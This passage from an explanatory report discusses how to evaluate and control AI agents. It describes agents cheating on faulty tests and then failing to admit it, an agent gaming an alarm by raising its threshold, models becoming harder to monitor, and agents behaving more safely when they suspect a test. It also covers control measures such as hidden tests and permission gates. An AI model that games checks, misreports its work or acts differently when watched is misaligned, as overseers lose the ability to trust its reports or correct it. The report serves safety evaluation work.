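The results have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The effect is strong for some models in some conditions, but nobody yet knows how common it is in ordinary use.

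The shared record couples the agents that use it, and tests of single agents cannot reveal this coupling. Suppose one cloud agent clears an alarm by raising its threshold, and the system marks the ticket as solved because the alarm has stopped. Other agents that search old tickets will find the raised threshold recorded as a solution. The company can make that less likely by closing a ticket only after the service passes a separate test that the agents cannot see. It should also keep reviewers of a change from reading each other's votes before voting.

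### When a model can suspect a test

Asking the agent is the simplest way to check for such behaviour, but the check is weak. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which all five models cheated. When asked, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Some also wrote little reasoning for the steps where they cheated.

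Developers commonly monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening in the models AISI tested before release.

All the calculations from failure-free operation depend on a system behaving in the test as it will in use. The shuttle's detector may do better on mannequins than on people, but it does not respond to being tested. A language model can detect signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a conveniently placed password, and those signs can influence what it does.

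Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and once in 100,000 when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test tasks and 1% of real ones, it will take a harmful action in about one in 9,000 test tasks and one in 1,000 real tasks. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still understate the rate in real use.

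An agent's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm unless it changes the agent's behaviour, so the important measurement is how much its behaviour changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that developers do not report enough about this effect. Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report how large the effect was, or whether it made the choices safer or more dangerous. According to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari), Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness could make behavioural tests weaker evidence, and that its methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect.

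The cloud company can reduce the problem by replaying real tickets as tests, and by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. Neither method can show that the agent didn't notice it was being tested. The problem affects evidence about the barriers around the agent much less. An agent without permission to delete a backup cannot delete it, whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and engineers can test the gate directly by sending it forbidden requests.

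The company will also need records from real use, though little comparable data exists so far. Pan, Hong and Xie find that existing collections of agent incidents do not record how much the agents were used, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them. They recommend logging every failure together with the number of tool calls or hours of work, the versions of the model and tools, and the permissions in force. Until such records show that the controls work, Pan, Hong and Xie would require a person's confirmation in early uses and withhold permission for irreversible actions. The cloud agent would therefore start by diagnosing problems and proposing repairs, and would be allowed to restart programs unattended long before it could delete anything.
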